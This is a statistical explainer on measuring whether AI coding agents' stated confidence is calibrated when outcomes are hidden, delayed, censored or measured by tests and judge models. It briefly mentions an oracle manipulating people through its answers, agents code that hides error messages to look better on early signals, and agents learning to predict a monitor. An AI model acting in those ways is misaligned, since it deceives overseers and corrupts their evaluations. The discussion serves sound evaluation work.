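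Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply the idea to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They worry that a very capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate people. In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates this with a standard kind of machine learning in which the training cases are picked at random.

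Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the published forecast. For example, a company might earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing the forecast changed the profit to 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a published forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. After training, the error disappeared for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. A published forecast of 10.5 would have matched its own result, but the design trains only on hidden forecasts. An operator who trains an agent on hidden scores should therefore expect the visible ones to look miscalibrated.

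Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict the effect of the second one's answer. A company has a similar problem if it hides its agent's score but shows reviewers another model's score for the same change, because the two scores will often agree and prompt the same repairs.

### What hidden scores cost

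When the company hides a score, people lose its benefit. In the repair example, a change with a score of 0.5 succeeds 90% of the time if reviewers see the score and 50% of the time if it runs without review. Hiding 100 of these scores causes about 40 extra failures and lets the company estimate the 50% success rate to within about 10 percentage points. If each failure loses nine times what a success gains, the company loses 400 times the gain from one success, minus the value of the reviewers' time it saves. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many hidden scores.

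*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many scores to withhold when the purpose is to refit a model. Its example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group get standard care without a score, so doctors miss some who need aspirin. If the group is too small, the refitted score is less accurate for everyone else. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the paper estimates the best holdout size at 10,271, or 2.6%, using simulated data in place of the original records. A second method gave 13,313.

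Small organisations have to withhold a larger share of scores. If a model's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of training cases, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. By that rule, a health service with 4,000 pregnancies would withhold about a quarter of its scores, or 1,000.

A company can't avoid this drawback by using cases in which a reviewer saw the score and did nothing, because reviewers choose which changes to leave alone. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This reduces the feedback but leaves less data, and the remaining cases may be unusual.

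Hiding the scores may also fail if reviewers have learned the agent's habits. Someone who has seen hundreds of low scores for database migrations may check the next migration carefully even without seeing its score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate staff handle the cases without scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to a model, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This shows whether the model helps, which can't be determined from its calibration.

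For irreversible actions, a company may be unwilling to withhold a warning even once. It then has to accept a less reliable score for those actions.

Hiding scores sometimes saves money. Suppose the agent in the running example had proposed 1,200 changes, all with a confidence of 0.8, and the company had hidden the score for a random 200. The other 1,000 are the changes already described in that example.

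| Score | Changes | Ran | Succeeded | Failed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 700 | 630 | 70 | 300 |
| Hidden | 200 | 120 | 114 | 6 | 80 |

Reviewers who didn't see the 0.8 score approved fewer changes and let through fewer bad ones. If a failure loses 9 units, the changes with visible scores broke even, while those with hidden scores gained 60 units, or 0.3 per change. The hidden group had only six failures, so the 95% interval for that difference is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.58. Showing the score probably does harm. The 80 blocked changes still have no labels, so the hidden group's success rate could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, and the company can't tell whether 0.8 was right.

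## Outcomes that arrive late

Even a change that runs may have no label when the company wants to check its agent. A week after the 700 approved changes in the running example go live, 665 show no sign of trouble, but some of those will fail later. Other changes never get a label because the company retires the service before a fault can appear, or someone stops the agent before it finishes the task. A company that can't wait for the outcome may use an early sign instead, such as a week without alerts.

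An outcome is censored when observation ends before anyone knows it. Let T be the time at which a change fails and C the time at which the company stops watching it. The log records the earlier of the two times and which one it was. If C came first, the analyst knows only that the change had not failed by then.

New code can look durable if we ignore how long it has been observed. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects over about a year. By the end, 75.8% of the agents' lines were untouched, compared with 65.6% of the human lines. But the agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time to change them. After adjusting for how long each line had been observed and comparing lines within the same project, Xia and Miller found no clear difference: agents' lines changed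 at 1.11 times the rate of human lines (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45).

The reason observation ended also matters. If the company counts failures every Friday, the cutoff is unrelated to any particular change, and statisticians call the censoring non-informative. Censoring is informative if the reason is linked to the outcome. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond badly to a drug and move to another hospital, which leaves the better-off patients in the data. For agents, censoring by a 30-step limit is non-informative because the limit applies however well a run is going, but censoring is informative when a monitor stops runs because they seem to be failing.

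### Failures that have not surfaced yet

Suppose 70 of the 700 changes eventually fail, but only 35 of the failures show within a week. The success rate after one week is 95%, so the agent's confidence of 0.8 looks 15 points too low, when the real gap is 10 points. If older batches show that half of all failures appear in the first week, the company can correct for the delay by estimating 35/0.5 = 70 failures. This estimate has a 95% range of about 47 to 93 failures from chance alone, which means a success rate between 87% and 93%.

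The correction assumes that failures still take as long to surface as they used to. Suppose half of the 700 changes affect the user interface, where faults show quickly, and half affect billing, where many show only at the end of the month.

| Kind of change | Changes | Failed in week one | Failed eventually | Success after a week | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 350 | 28 | 30 | 92% | 91% |
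| Billing | 350 | 7 | 40 | 98% | 89% |
| All | 700 | 35 | 70 | 95% | 90% |

After a week, billing changes look safer than interface changes, but they eventually fail more often. An agent that correctly gave billing changes lower confidence would seem, at one week, to have ranked the two in the wrong order.

If all of next month's 700 changes affect billing, 14 will fail in the first week and 80 in total. Dividing 14 by 0.5 gives 28 failures and a success rate of 96%, when the true rate is 89%. The company can avoid this error by using a separate share for each kind of change. For billing, the share is 7/40, or 0.175, and dividing 14 by 0.175 gives the correct total of 80. But this only works for differences the company knows about. A new agent that tests its code more thoroughly may leave mainly the faults that take months to appear, and the company can't tell from the old batches how long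 those will take.

### Delayed-feedback models

Advertisers have studied this problem closely because people often buy something long after clicking on an advertisement. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle notes that a purchase or other "conversion" can happen up to a month after the click. He adds a second model that predicts the delay, which helps distinguish users who will never convert from those who may still do so.

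Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, set out the mathematics. For an agent, the late event is a failure instead of a purchase. Let p be the probability that a change eventually fails, and s(e) the share of eventual failures that take longer than time e to surface. If a change has shown no fault by time e, the probability that it will fail later is

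p × s(e) / (1 − p + p × s(e))

With p = 0.1 and half of failures surfacing after the first week, this is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. Across the 665 changes with no fault so far, that comes to 35 more failures, as before. This method improves on dividing by 0.5 because it lets p and s differ from one change to the next. The software alternates between estimating the chance that each change with no fault so far will fail later and refitting p and s to those estimates.

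As with labels for blocked changes, p shouldn't come from the agent. The agent's own estimate of the failure probability, 0.2, would give 74 more failures instead of 35, and a success rate of 84%.

Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, in which the same fraction of the remaining conversions arrives each day. But in one advertising dataset used in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An exponential curve fitted to that first day would predict that 99.8% had arrived within a week. Yoshikawa and Imai estimated the curve's shape from the data, and predicted conversions better than the exponential model on a real dataset. Even a flexible curve describes only past delays, however, and Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues warn in *Handling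 many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) that delays also change over time.

### Fixed windows and the cost of waiting

Lenders usually avoid modelling the delay by choosing a performance window, a fixed period after which they label every loan. Banasik and Crook's study of a British lender used 12 months. A company could likewise define success as "no failure within 30 days". This definition requires no assumption about delays and specifies exactly which event the agent should predict, but it counts work as successful even if a fault appears on day 31.

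The company also has to leave out every change less than 30 days old, including those that have already failed. Suppose 70 of its 700 older changes failed, and it adds the 35 known failures from last week's batch of 700. It will count 105 failures among 735 changes, and the measured success rate will fall from 90% to 86% because last week's batch contributed only failures. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) applies this rule in a score that drops each case once its planned observation time has passed, whatever has happened to it. Using the score requires knowing the planned time for every case.

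A fixed window therefore excludes the newest work. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined 6,774 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) by five coding agents, looking for fixes within 30 days of merging (acceptance into the main code). Of these, 4,505 had been merged early enough to be followed for the full 30 days. Claude Code had the fewest merges, and the window excluded 67 of its 130. Two of the remaining 63 needed a fix, which gives a 95% interval for its fix rate of about 1% to 11%, too wide for a useful comparison with the other agents. All the merges dated from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer models had largely replaced the agents studied by the time the paper appeared in September 2026.

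The table shows what the company in the example gains by waiting, assuming 80% of failures surface within 30 days and all of them within 180 days.

| Wait | Failures seen | Estimated success rate | 95% range from chance | Estimate if the share surfacing is 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 35 | 90% | ±3.2 points | 87.5% |
| 30 days | 56 | 90% | ±2.5 points | 88.6% |
| 180 days | 70 | 90% | ±2.2 points | 88.9% |

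Waiting six months mainly makes the estimate less dependent on the assumed share, and only slightly more precise. If the company replaces its agent every three months and uses a 180-day window, the first labels for each agent arrive three months after the company retires it. The company would do better to estimate the current agent's success rate from early failures, and to keep following older batches to check whether the assumed share was right.

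### Weighting for changes nobody followed to the end

A company may also lose track of some changes partway through its window. Suppose it wants 180-day outcomes for the 700 changes, and 40 fail in the first ten days. On day 10, it stops monitoring a random fifth of the other 660. Later, 24 of the 528 it still monitors fail.

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights work like the propensity weights for blocked actions. A case counts for more if observation was likely to end before its outcome was known. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) gives the usual version for the Brier score. Let G(t) be the probability that the company is still watching a change at time t. A failure at time t gets a weight of 1/G(t), and a change still working at the end of the window, time T, gets 1/G(T). Changes the company lost track of get zero.

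| What happened | Changes | Weight | Count after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed by day 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Monitoring stopped on day 10 | 132 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed later | 24 | 1.25 | 30 |
| Still working on day 180 | 504 | 1.25 | 630 |

The weighted success rate is 90%, which is correct. Leaving out the 132 changes without weighting the others would give 89%, and counting them as successes would give 91%.

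These errors are small because the company chose the 132 at random. Suppose its engineers had instead switched off the services that looked shaky, including all 30 that would have failed later. The weights would then give a success rate of 94%. As with blocked changes, separate weights for shaky and sound services would remove this bias only if the log recorded which services looked shaky and the engineers had left some of those running.

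It is also generally impossible to tell from the data whether censoring was informative. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, therefore calculate worst-case bounds on the Brier score. At a fixed time, each censored case widens the bounds by |1 − 2c|, where c is the stated confidence. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome and adds nothing, while a forecast of 0.8 adds 0.6. In the example, the agent's Brier score lies between 0.095 and 0.208. They also compared prediction models on three real datasets, and their tests supported the ranking from the usual weights only on the mortgage data, which had little censoring.

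Lillelund and colleagues get a single score by assuming a particular statistical link between the time of failure and the time of censoring. Across 12 partly simulated datasets, this reduced the average error by 12% to 16% compared with the usual weights. The analyst still has to choose the link and generally can't tell from the data which one is right.

### The Trajectory Proper Score

For an agent that states its confidence at every step, the same problem arises when a run ends before the task does. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, published in May, propose the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS). For a run of T steps, it is

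TPS = Σ wₜ × S(Fₜ, Y)

where Fₜ is the confidence at step t, Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, S is any strictly proper score, and the weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. Higher scores are better. The agent gets the highest expected score only if its confidence at every step equals the true chance of eventual success given the history so far. The default weights are 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)), which emphasise early steps, when there is more time to intervene.

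Suppose an agent states confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 over three steps, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Raghu and colleagues mainly use the logarithmic score, which for a stated confidence F is ln F after a success and ln(1 − F) after a failure. The weighted average of the step scores is −0.32 if the run succeeds and −1.64 if it fails.

If a step limit ends the run before either happens, the censored version averages the two scores, weighted by the chance q that the run would have succeeded had it continued. With q = 0.3, the score is 0.3 × (−0.32) + 0.7 × (−1.64) = −1.24. A tester can estimate q by restoring the run from a snapshot several times and letting it finish each time. Without an estimate, Raghu and colleagues set q to zero, which scores the run as a failure.

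The censored version requires two assumptions. The first is that, for a given task, the stopping time is independent of when the outcome would have become clear. The second is that the stop provides no information about success beyond what the history up to that point provides. A fixed step limit satisfies both. A monitor that stops runs that look likely to fail violates the first, and also violates the second if it uses information missing from the history, such as the model's internal activity.

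Raghu and colleagues tested the score on 500 runs of WebShop, a simulated online shop, with Gemma 4 31B as the agent.

| How the run ended | Runs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 163 | Scored with the known outcome |
| Reached the step limit | 145 | Scored with q = 0 |
| Output the software could not read | 192 | Excluded |

The runs that reached the limit took 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the completed runs, which suggests that their tasks were harder. But the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Evaluating only the completed runs would have left out the harder tasks, and the confidence scores would not have revealed the omission.

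On completed runs alone, the agent's recalibrated confidence scored −0.816. Counting the 145 stopped runs as failures raised the score to −0.657, although neither the agent nor its forecasts had changed. The recalibrated confidence was fairly low, so the penalty for these runs was small. Another measure of confidence, based on the probabilities of the words the agent wrote, was usually above 0.5, and its score fell by 2.07. The way a tester treats stopped runs can therefore change which measure of confidence looks better.

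Setting q to zero also changes the event that the agent has to predict. If an agent would eventually complete 80% of its tasks, but only 60% within the step limit, it gets the best score by stating 0.6. For an operator who will enforce the same limit in real use, 0.6 is the right number, and the runs that reached the limit are known failures. The 192 runs with unreadable output are probably failures for that operator too. Raghu and colleagues excluded them because such errors are probably linked to success, which would violate their assumptions.

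Changing the event the agent predicts is harder to justify when a monitor stops runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs would succeed if allowed to finish, and a monitor stops 30 runs, 10 of which would have succeeded. Counting stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, and leaving them out gives 71%. An agent trained on labels that count stopped runs as failures learns to predict what the monitor will do as well as whether its own work is sound. The company could instead restore a random sample of the stopped runs in a copy of the environment and let them finish.

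### Early signs in place of the outcome

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as an accepted example. Lowering blood pressure brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Researchers testing a new blood pressure drug therefore need only show that it lowers blood pressure.

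Two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths, even though these heartbeats had seemed to be an equally good surrogate. Patients who have extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. In the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

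A surrogate can therefore predict the outcome well and still lead to the wrong conclusion about a treatment. *Informed decision‐making* describes a stricter requirement that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. The surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once a doctor knows the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction. The surrogate used for the heart drugs failed this test because the drugs also affected survival in another way. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

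Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang make the requirement easier to meet by combining many early signs into a surrogate index. The analyst uses older data to learn how the long-run outcome depends on the early signs, then uses that relationship to predict outcomes for new cases. Suppose 95% of older changes that went a week without alerts eventually succeeded, and 60% of the rest did. If 90% of a new agent's changes go a week without alerts, its predicted success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5%. If 80% of an old agent's changes do, its predicted rate is 88%.

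*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. Here, these are that the company gave both agents comparable tasks, that a quiet week is equally good evidence whichever agent wrote the change, and that the older data still apply. The second assumption fails if the new agent writes code that hides error messages, because it will then have more quiet weeks but no fewer failures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a worse case, the surrogate paradox, in which a product change increases short-term use but drives customers away in the long run.

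Surrogate indices can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of data, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those from actual revenue. But choosing whom to treat by revenue in the first one to six months, instead of using that revenue to help predict long-run revenue, did not detectably improve on the company's usual practice.

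### How long agents' code lasts

Studies of merged code show that both the delay and the choice of label matter. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted a merge as fixed if people or a language model judged that a later pull request corrected that specific change. About half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The 50% in the running example is therefore realistic for a 30-day window, but would be too high if the company also counts later failures. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes come fastest in the first few weeks and then continue more slowly.

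*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code until someone changed them or 2025 ended. For the changed lines, the median delay was about 40 days. Only about a third of the commits (saved sets of changes) that altered agents' code were bug fixes, so a changed line often isn't evidence of a mistake. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted reverts, which undo a whole commit.

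| What counts as a failure | Period | Agents | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A revert (agent: Claude Code) | – | 1.1% of commits | 1.6% | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
| A fix to this specific change | 30 days | 3.7% of merges | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Any later fix to the same file | 30 days | 20.9% of merges | 14.7% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| A bug fix to the line | 180 days | 4.0% of lines | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
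| Any change to the line | At least 5 months | 28.0% of lines | 34.5% | Rahman and colleagues |

Agents do worse than people if fixes count as failures, but better if any change to a line counts. Whether agents' changes are reverted more or less often than people's depends on the agent. Those made by OpenHands, another coding agent, were reverted 34% more often. An agent that gave every merge a confidence of 0.95 would be almost perfectly calibrated if only fixes to the specific change counted as failures, but overconfident by 16 percentage points if any later fix to the same file counted. All these labels also miss faults that nobody has noticed.

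Early results don't always predict later ones. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that lines written by agents and by people changed at almost the same rate in the first 14 days (a ratio of 1.01). Over the whole period the ratio was 0.83, so a two-week study would have missed the difference. For bug fixes, however, Xia and Miller found no clear change in the ratio after the first three weeks. A company could use its own older batches to learn which labels settle early enough to use on a new agent.

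## Success measured by tests, judges and other proxies

Even when a label arrives on time, it is often a proxy, such as a passing test or the verdict of a judge model (a language model that grades the agent's work). A proxy imperfectly measures an outcome that has a true value. For example, a billing change either corrupts the invoices or it doesn't, whatever the tests show. Proxies therefore differ from early signs of an outcome still to come, and from cases with no single right verdict.

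A proxy can reject good work or pass bad work. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures it rejects.

### Patches that pass the tests

An experiment from March 2026 compared test results with the decisions of maintainers, who choose which changes an open-source project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems based on real issues in 12 Python projects. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the pass rate on the benchmark's tests.

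Maintainers also reject good work, so the researchers gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34% to 50%. This adjustment shrank the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate to 24 points, but about half of the patches that passed the tests still didn't meet the maintainers' standard.

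Dividing by 0.68 assumes that all the human patches were good, that maintainers reject good AI patches just as often, and that they never accept a bad one. If they accept 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the AI patches are good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the 50% estimate could be anywhere from 43% to 63%.

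The agents were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human authors usually revise their patches after review. Maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

The gap between passing tests and being merged matters for calibration. Suppose an agent assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 patches. If 80 pass the tests but maintainers would merge only 40, the agent is calibrated for passing tests but overconfident by 40 percentage points for getting its work merged.

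### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check for fixes to three.

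The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model found hard, which are the most likely to have bad tests. That is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set has bad tests.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An agent that is confident because it remembers a solution may be right on the benchmark, but its confidence is little evidence of how well it will do on new code.

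OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later retracted the recommendation after an audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review found problems in 200 of the 731 tasks, and human engineers found problems in 249. Many tests are too strict and can reject correct fixes. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass.

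Faulty tests affect some of the evidence that agents are overconfident. On the 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 70% success rate and passed 35%. If 30 of those tasks were broken and their tests rejected a correct patch every time, the real success rate would be 65% and most of the overconfidence would disappear. That is an extreme case, since the agent probably failed some of the broken tasks anyway and passed others it shouldn't have. Faulty tests can't explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro, which predicted 99% and passed 22%.

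### Correcting for known error rates

If a company knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the judge's overall success rate. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge passes a share q₁ of the successes and a share 1 − q₀ of the failures, so the rate it reports is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

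θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of real successes and fails 70% of real failures. In the running example, 90% of the 700 changes that ran succeeded, so the judge would pass 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 88.5% of the 700. Correcting for the judge's error rates gives (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 90%, the true success rate.

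The raw figure was close only because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The same judge greatly overstates the success of a worse agent.

| True success rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 40% | 56% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 75% | 79% |
| 90% | 88.5% |

In a reliability table, this judge would make a well-calibrated agent look underconfident in the low confidence bands and slightly overconfident in the high ones, so the company has to apply the correction to each band separately.

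It also has to estimate the error rates, by having people check some of the work that the judge graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of cases the judge graded, and people checked m₀ real failures and m₁ real successes. With 100 of each and 700 judged changes, the 95% range around 0.90 is about ±7 points. If the company had ignored the judge and instead had people check 200 randomly chosen changes, the range would have been about ±4 points.

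Lee and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They tested seven judge models, including Claude Opus 4.6, against human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on the same number of human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

For an agent that usually succeeds, the correction depends mostly on how often the judge rejects good work. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would rise from 90% to 97.5%. If its specificity were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the rate would only fall to 86%. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, recommend varying the error rates like this when nobody knows them well, to see whether the conclusion still holds.

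### When the correction breaks down

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the judge separates good work from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small denominator magnifies every error in the other figures. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, half the code was wrong and models judged it correctly 53% of the time. That implies a denominator of about 0.06, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes an error of about 17 points.

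*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case where the denominator is effectively zero. In tests of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, the automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects in them. A gate that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so the correction becomes 0/0.

The judge model behind this system did detect signs of the defects, and its notes on a later set of 220 conversations flagged a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 problems it noted with the cart or order confirmation were filed under brand voice. These scores didn't affect the gate anyway, because its developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A company in this position could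 get some information about defects from the judge's notes, but not from the gate's pass rate.

A judge's error rates can also change with the agent it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared rates were wrong for at least one of them. A company that measures its judge's errors on last year's agent and applies them to this year's could make the same mistake.

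### Judging changes that never ran

A judge's error rates may also depend on whether the action ran. For a change that ran, the judge can read logs and test results, but for a blocked one it has only the proposed code. Suppose the company asks its judge about the 300 blocked changes, and the judge now passes 90% of those that would have succeeded and fails only 50% of those that would have failed. The true rate is 40%, so the judge reports

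0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66

The table shows what the company would conclude about the blocked changes and about all 1,000.

| Method | Blocked changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 66% | 82% |
| Corrected with the rates for changes that ran | 55% | 80% |
| Corrected with the right rates for each group | 40% | 75% |

The middle row is the most misleading because the company has made a correction and finds that the agent's confidence of 0.8 was exactly right.

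To learn the right rates, the company needs true outcomes for some blocked changes, from random exceptions or faithful copies. If the judge graded all 300 changes and the company ran 30 at random, with 12 succeeding and 18 failing, rates estimated from those 30 would give a corrected success rate for blocked changes with a margin of about ±40 points. The 30 outcomes alone give a success rate of 40%, with a margin of about ±18 points.

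### Correcting selection and measurement together

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) studies decisions that affect both the true outcome and its measurement. Its example is an algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need when choosing patients for a care programme. Among patients without high need, costs wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled, but only 37% of those not enrolled. Enrolled patients probably get closer supervision, which costs money however ill they are.

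Their method makes two corrections. It reweights the labelled cases to resemble the full population, much as propensity weights do. It also replaces the score for each proxy label with one that has the right average. If α is the share of failures the judge passes and β the share of successes it fails, a passing label on an action with confidence c scores

[(1 − α)ℓ(c, 1) − βℓ(c, 0)] / (1 − α − β)

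where ℓ(c, 1) and ℓ(c, 0) are the ordinary scores for a success and a failure. A failing label gets the mirror image, with α and β swapped and the two scores swapped.

At a confidence of 0.8, the ordinary Brier score is 0.04 for a success and 0.64 for a failure. For the judge with α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the corrected score is −0.006 for a pass and 0.917 for a fail. Individual corrected scores mean little, but with 88.5% passes they average 0.10, the true Brier score for the 700 changes. The judge's uncorrected labels would have given 0.109.

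Making only one of the two corrections can leave a large error. Suppose the log records which services were mid-migration, so labels are missing at random, and the judge grades the 700 changes that ran.

| | Judge's labels as they are | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that ran | 88.5% | 90% |
| Reweighted to all 1,000 | 79% | 75% |

Guerdan and colleagues make every assumption that reweighting needs, including overlap, and also assume that, for a given decision, the proxy's error rates are the same for every kind of case. The analyst must know those rates or estimate them from "anchors", which are cases whose true probability of success is known. For example, the share of changes a judge passes among a kind that always works is the judge's sensitivity, and the share it fails among a kind that can never work is its specificity.

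Correcting for measurement error can help much less when the error rates are estimated. In one simulation, a model that allowed for neither the decision nor measurement error was right 53% of the time. A model that allowed for both, using the true error rates, was right 73% of the time. With estimated error rates and weights, its accuracy fell to 66%, below the 68% for a model that allowed for the decision but ignored measurement error.

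### Many cheap labels and a small audit

A company can avoid estimating error rates by having people audit a random sample of the judge's verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of true outcomes. Their estimate of an average is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

The first term is the judge's average verdict on the N unaudited cases. The second is the judge's average error on the n audited cases, where Yᵢ is the true outcome. This works like the doubly robust estimate, with the judge's verdict as the prediction and every case equally likely to be audited, except that the audited cases are a separate set.

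Suppose the judge grades 10,000 changes and passes 88.5%. People audit another 400 chosen at random from the same work and find 360 successes and 40 failures. The judge failed 18 of the successes and passed 12 of the failures, so its pass rate on this sample was 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points, too low. Adding 1.5 points to the judge's 88.5% gives an estimated success rate of 90%.

The interval depends on the quality of the judge.

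| Method | 95% range | Equivalent audit without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | ±2.9 points | 400 |
| Audit plus this judge | ±2.8 points | 456 |
| Audit plus a judge with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.95 | ±1.6 points | 1,341 |

Ten thousand verdicts from the first judge add only as much information as 56 more human checks would. With the better judge, the audit is as informative as one with more than three times as many human checks. The same method works for any average, including the Brier score and the success rate within a confidence band.

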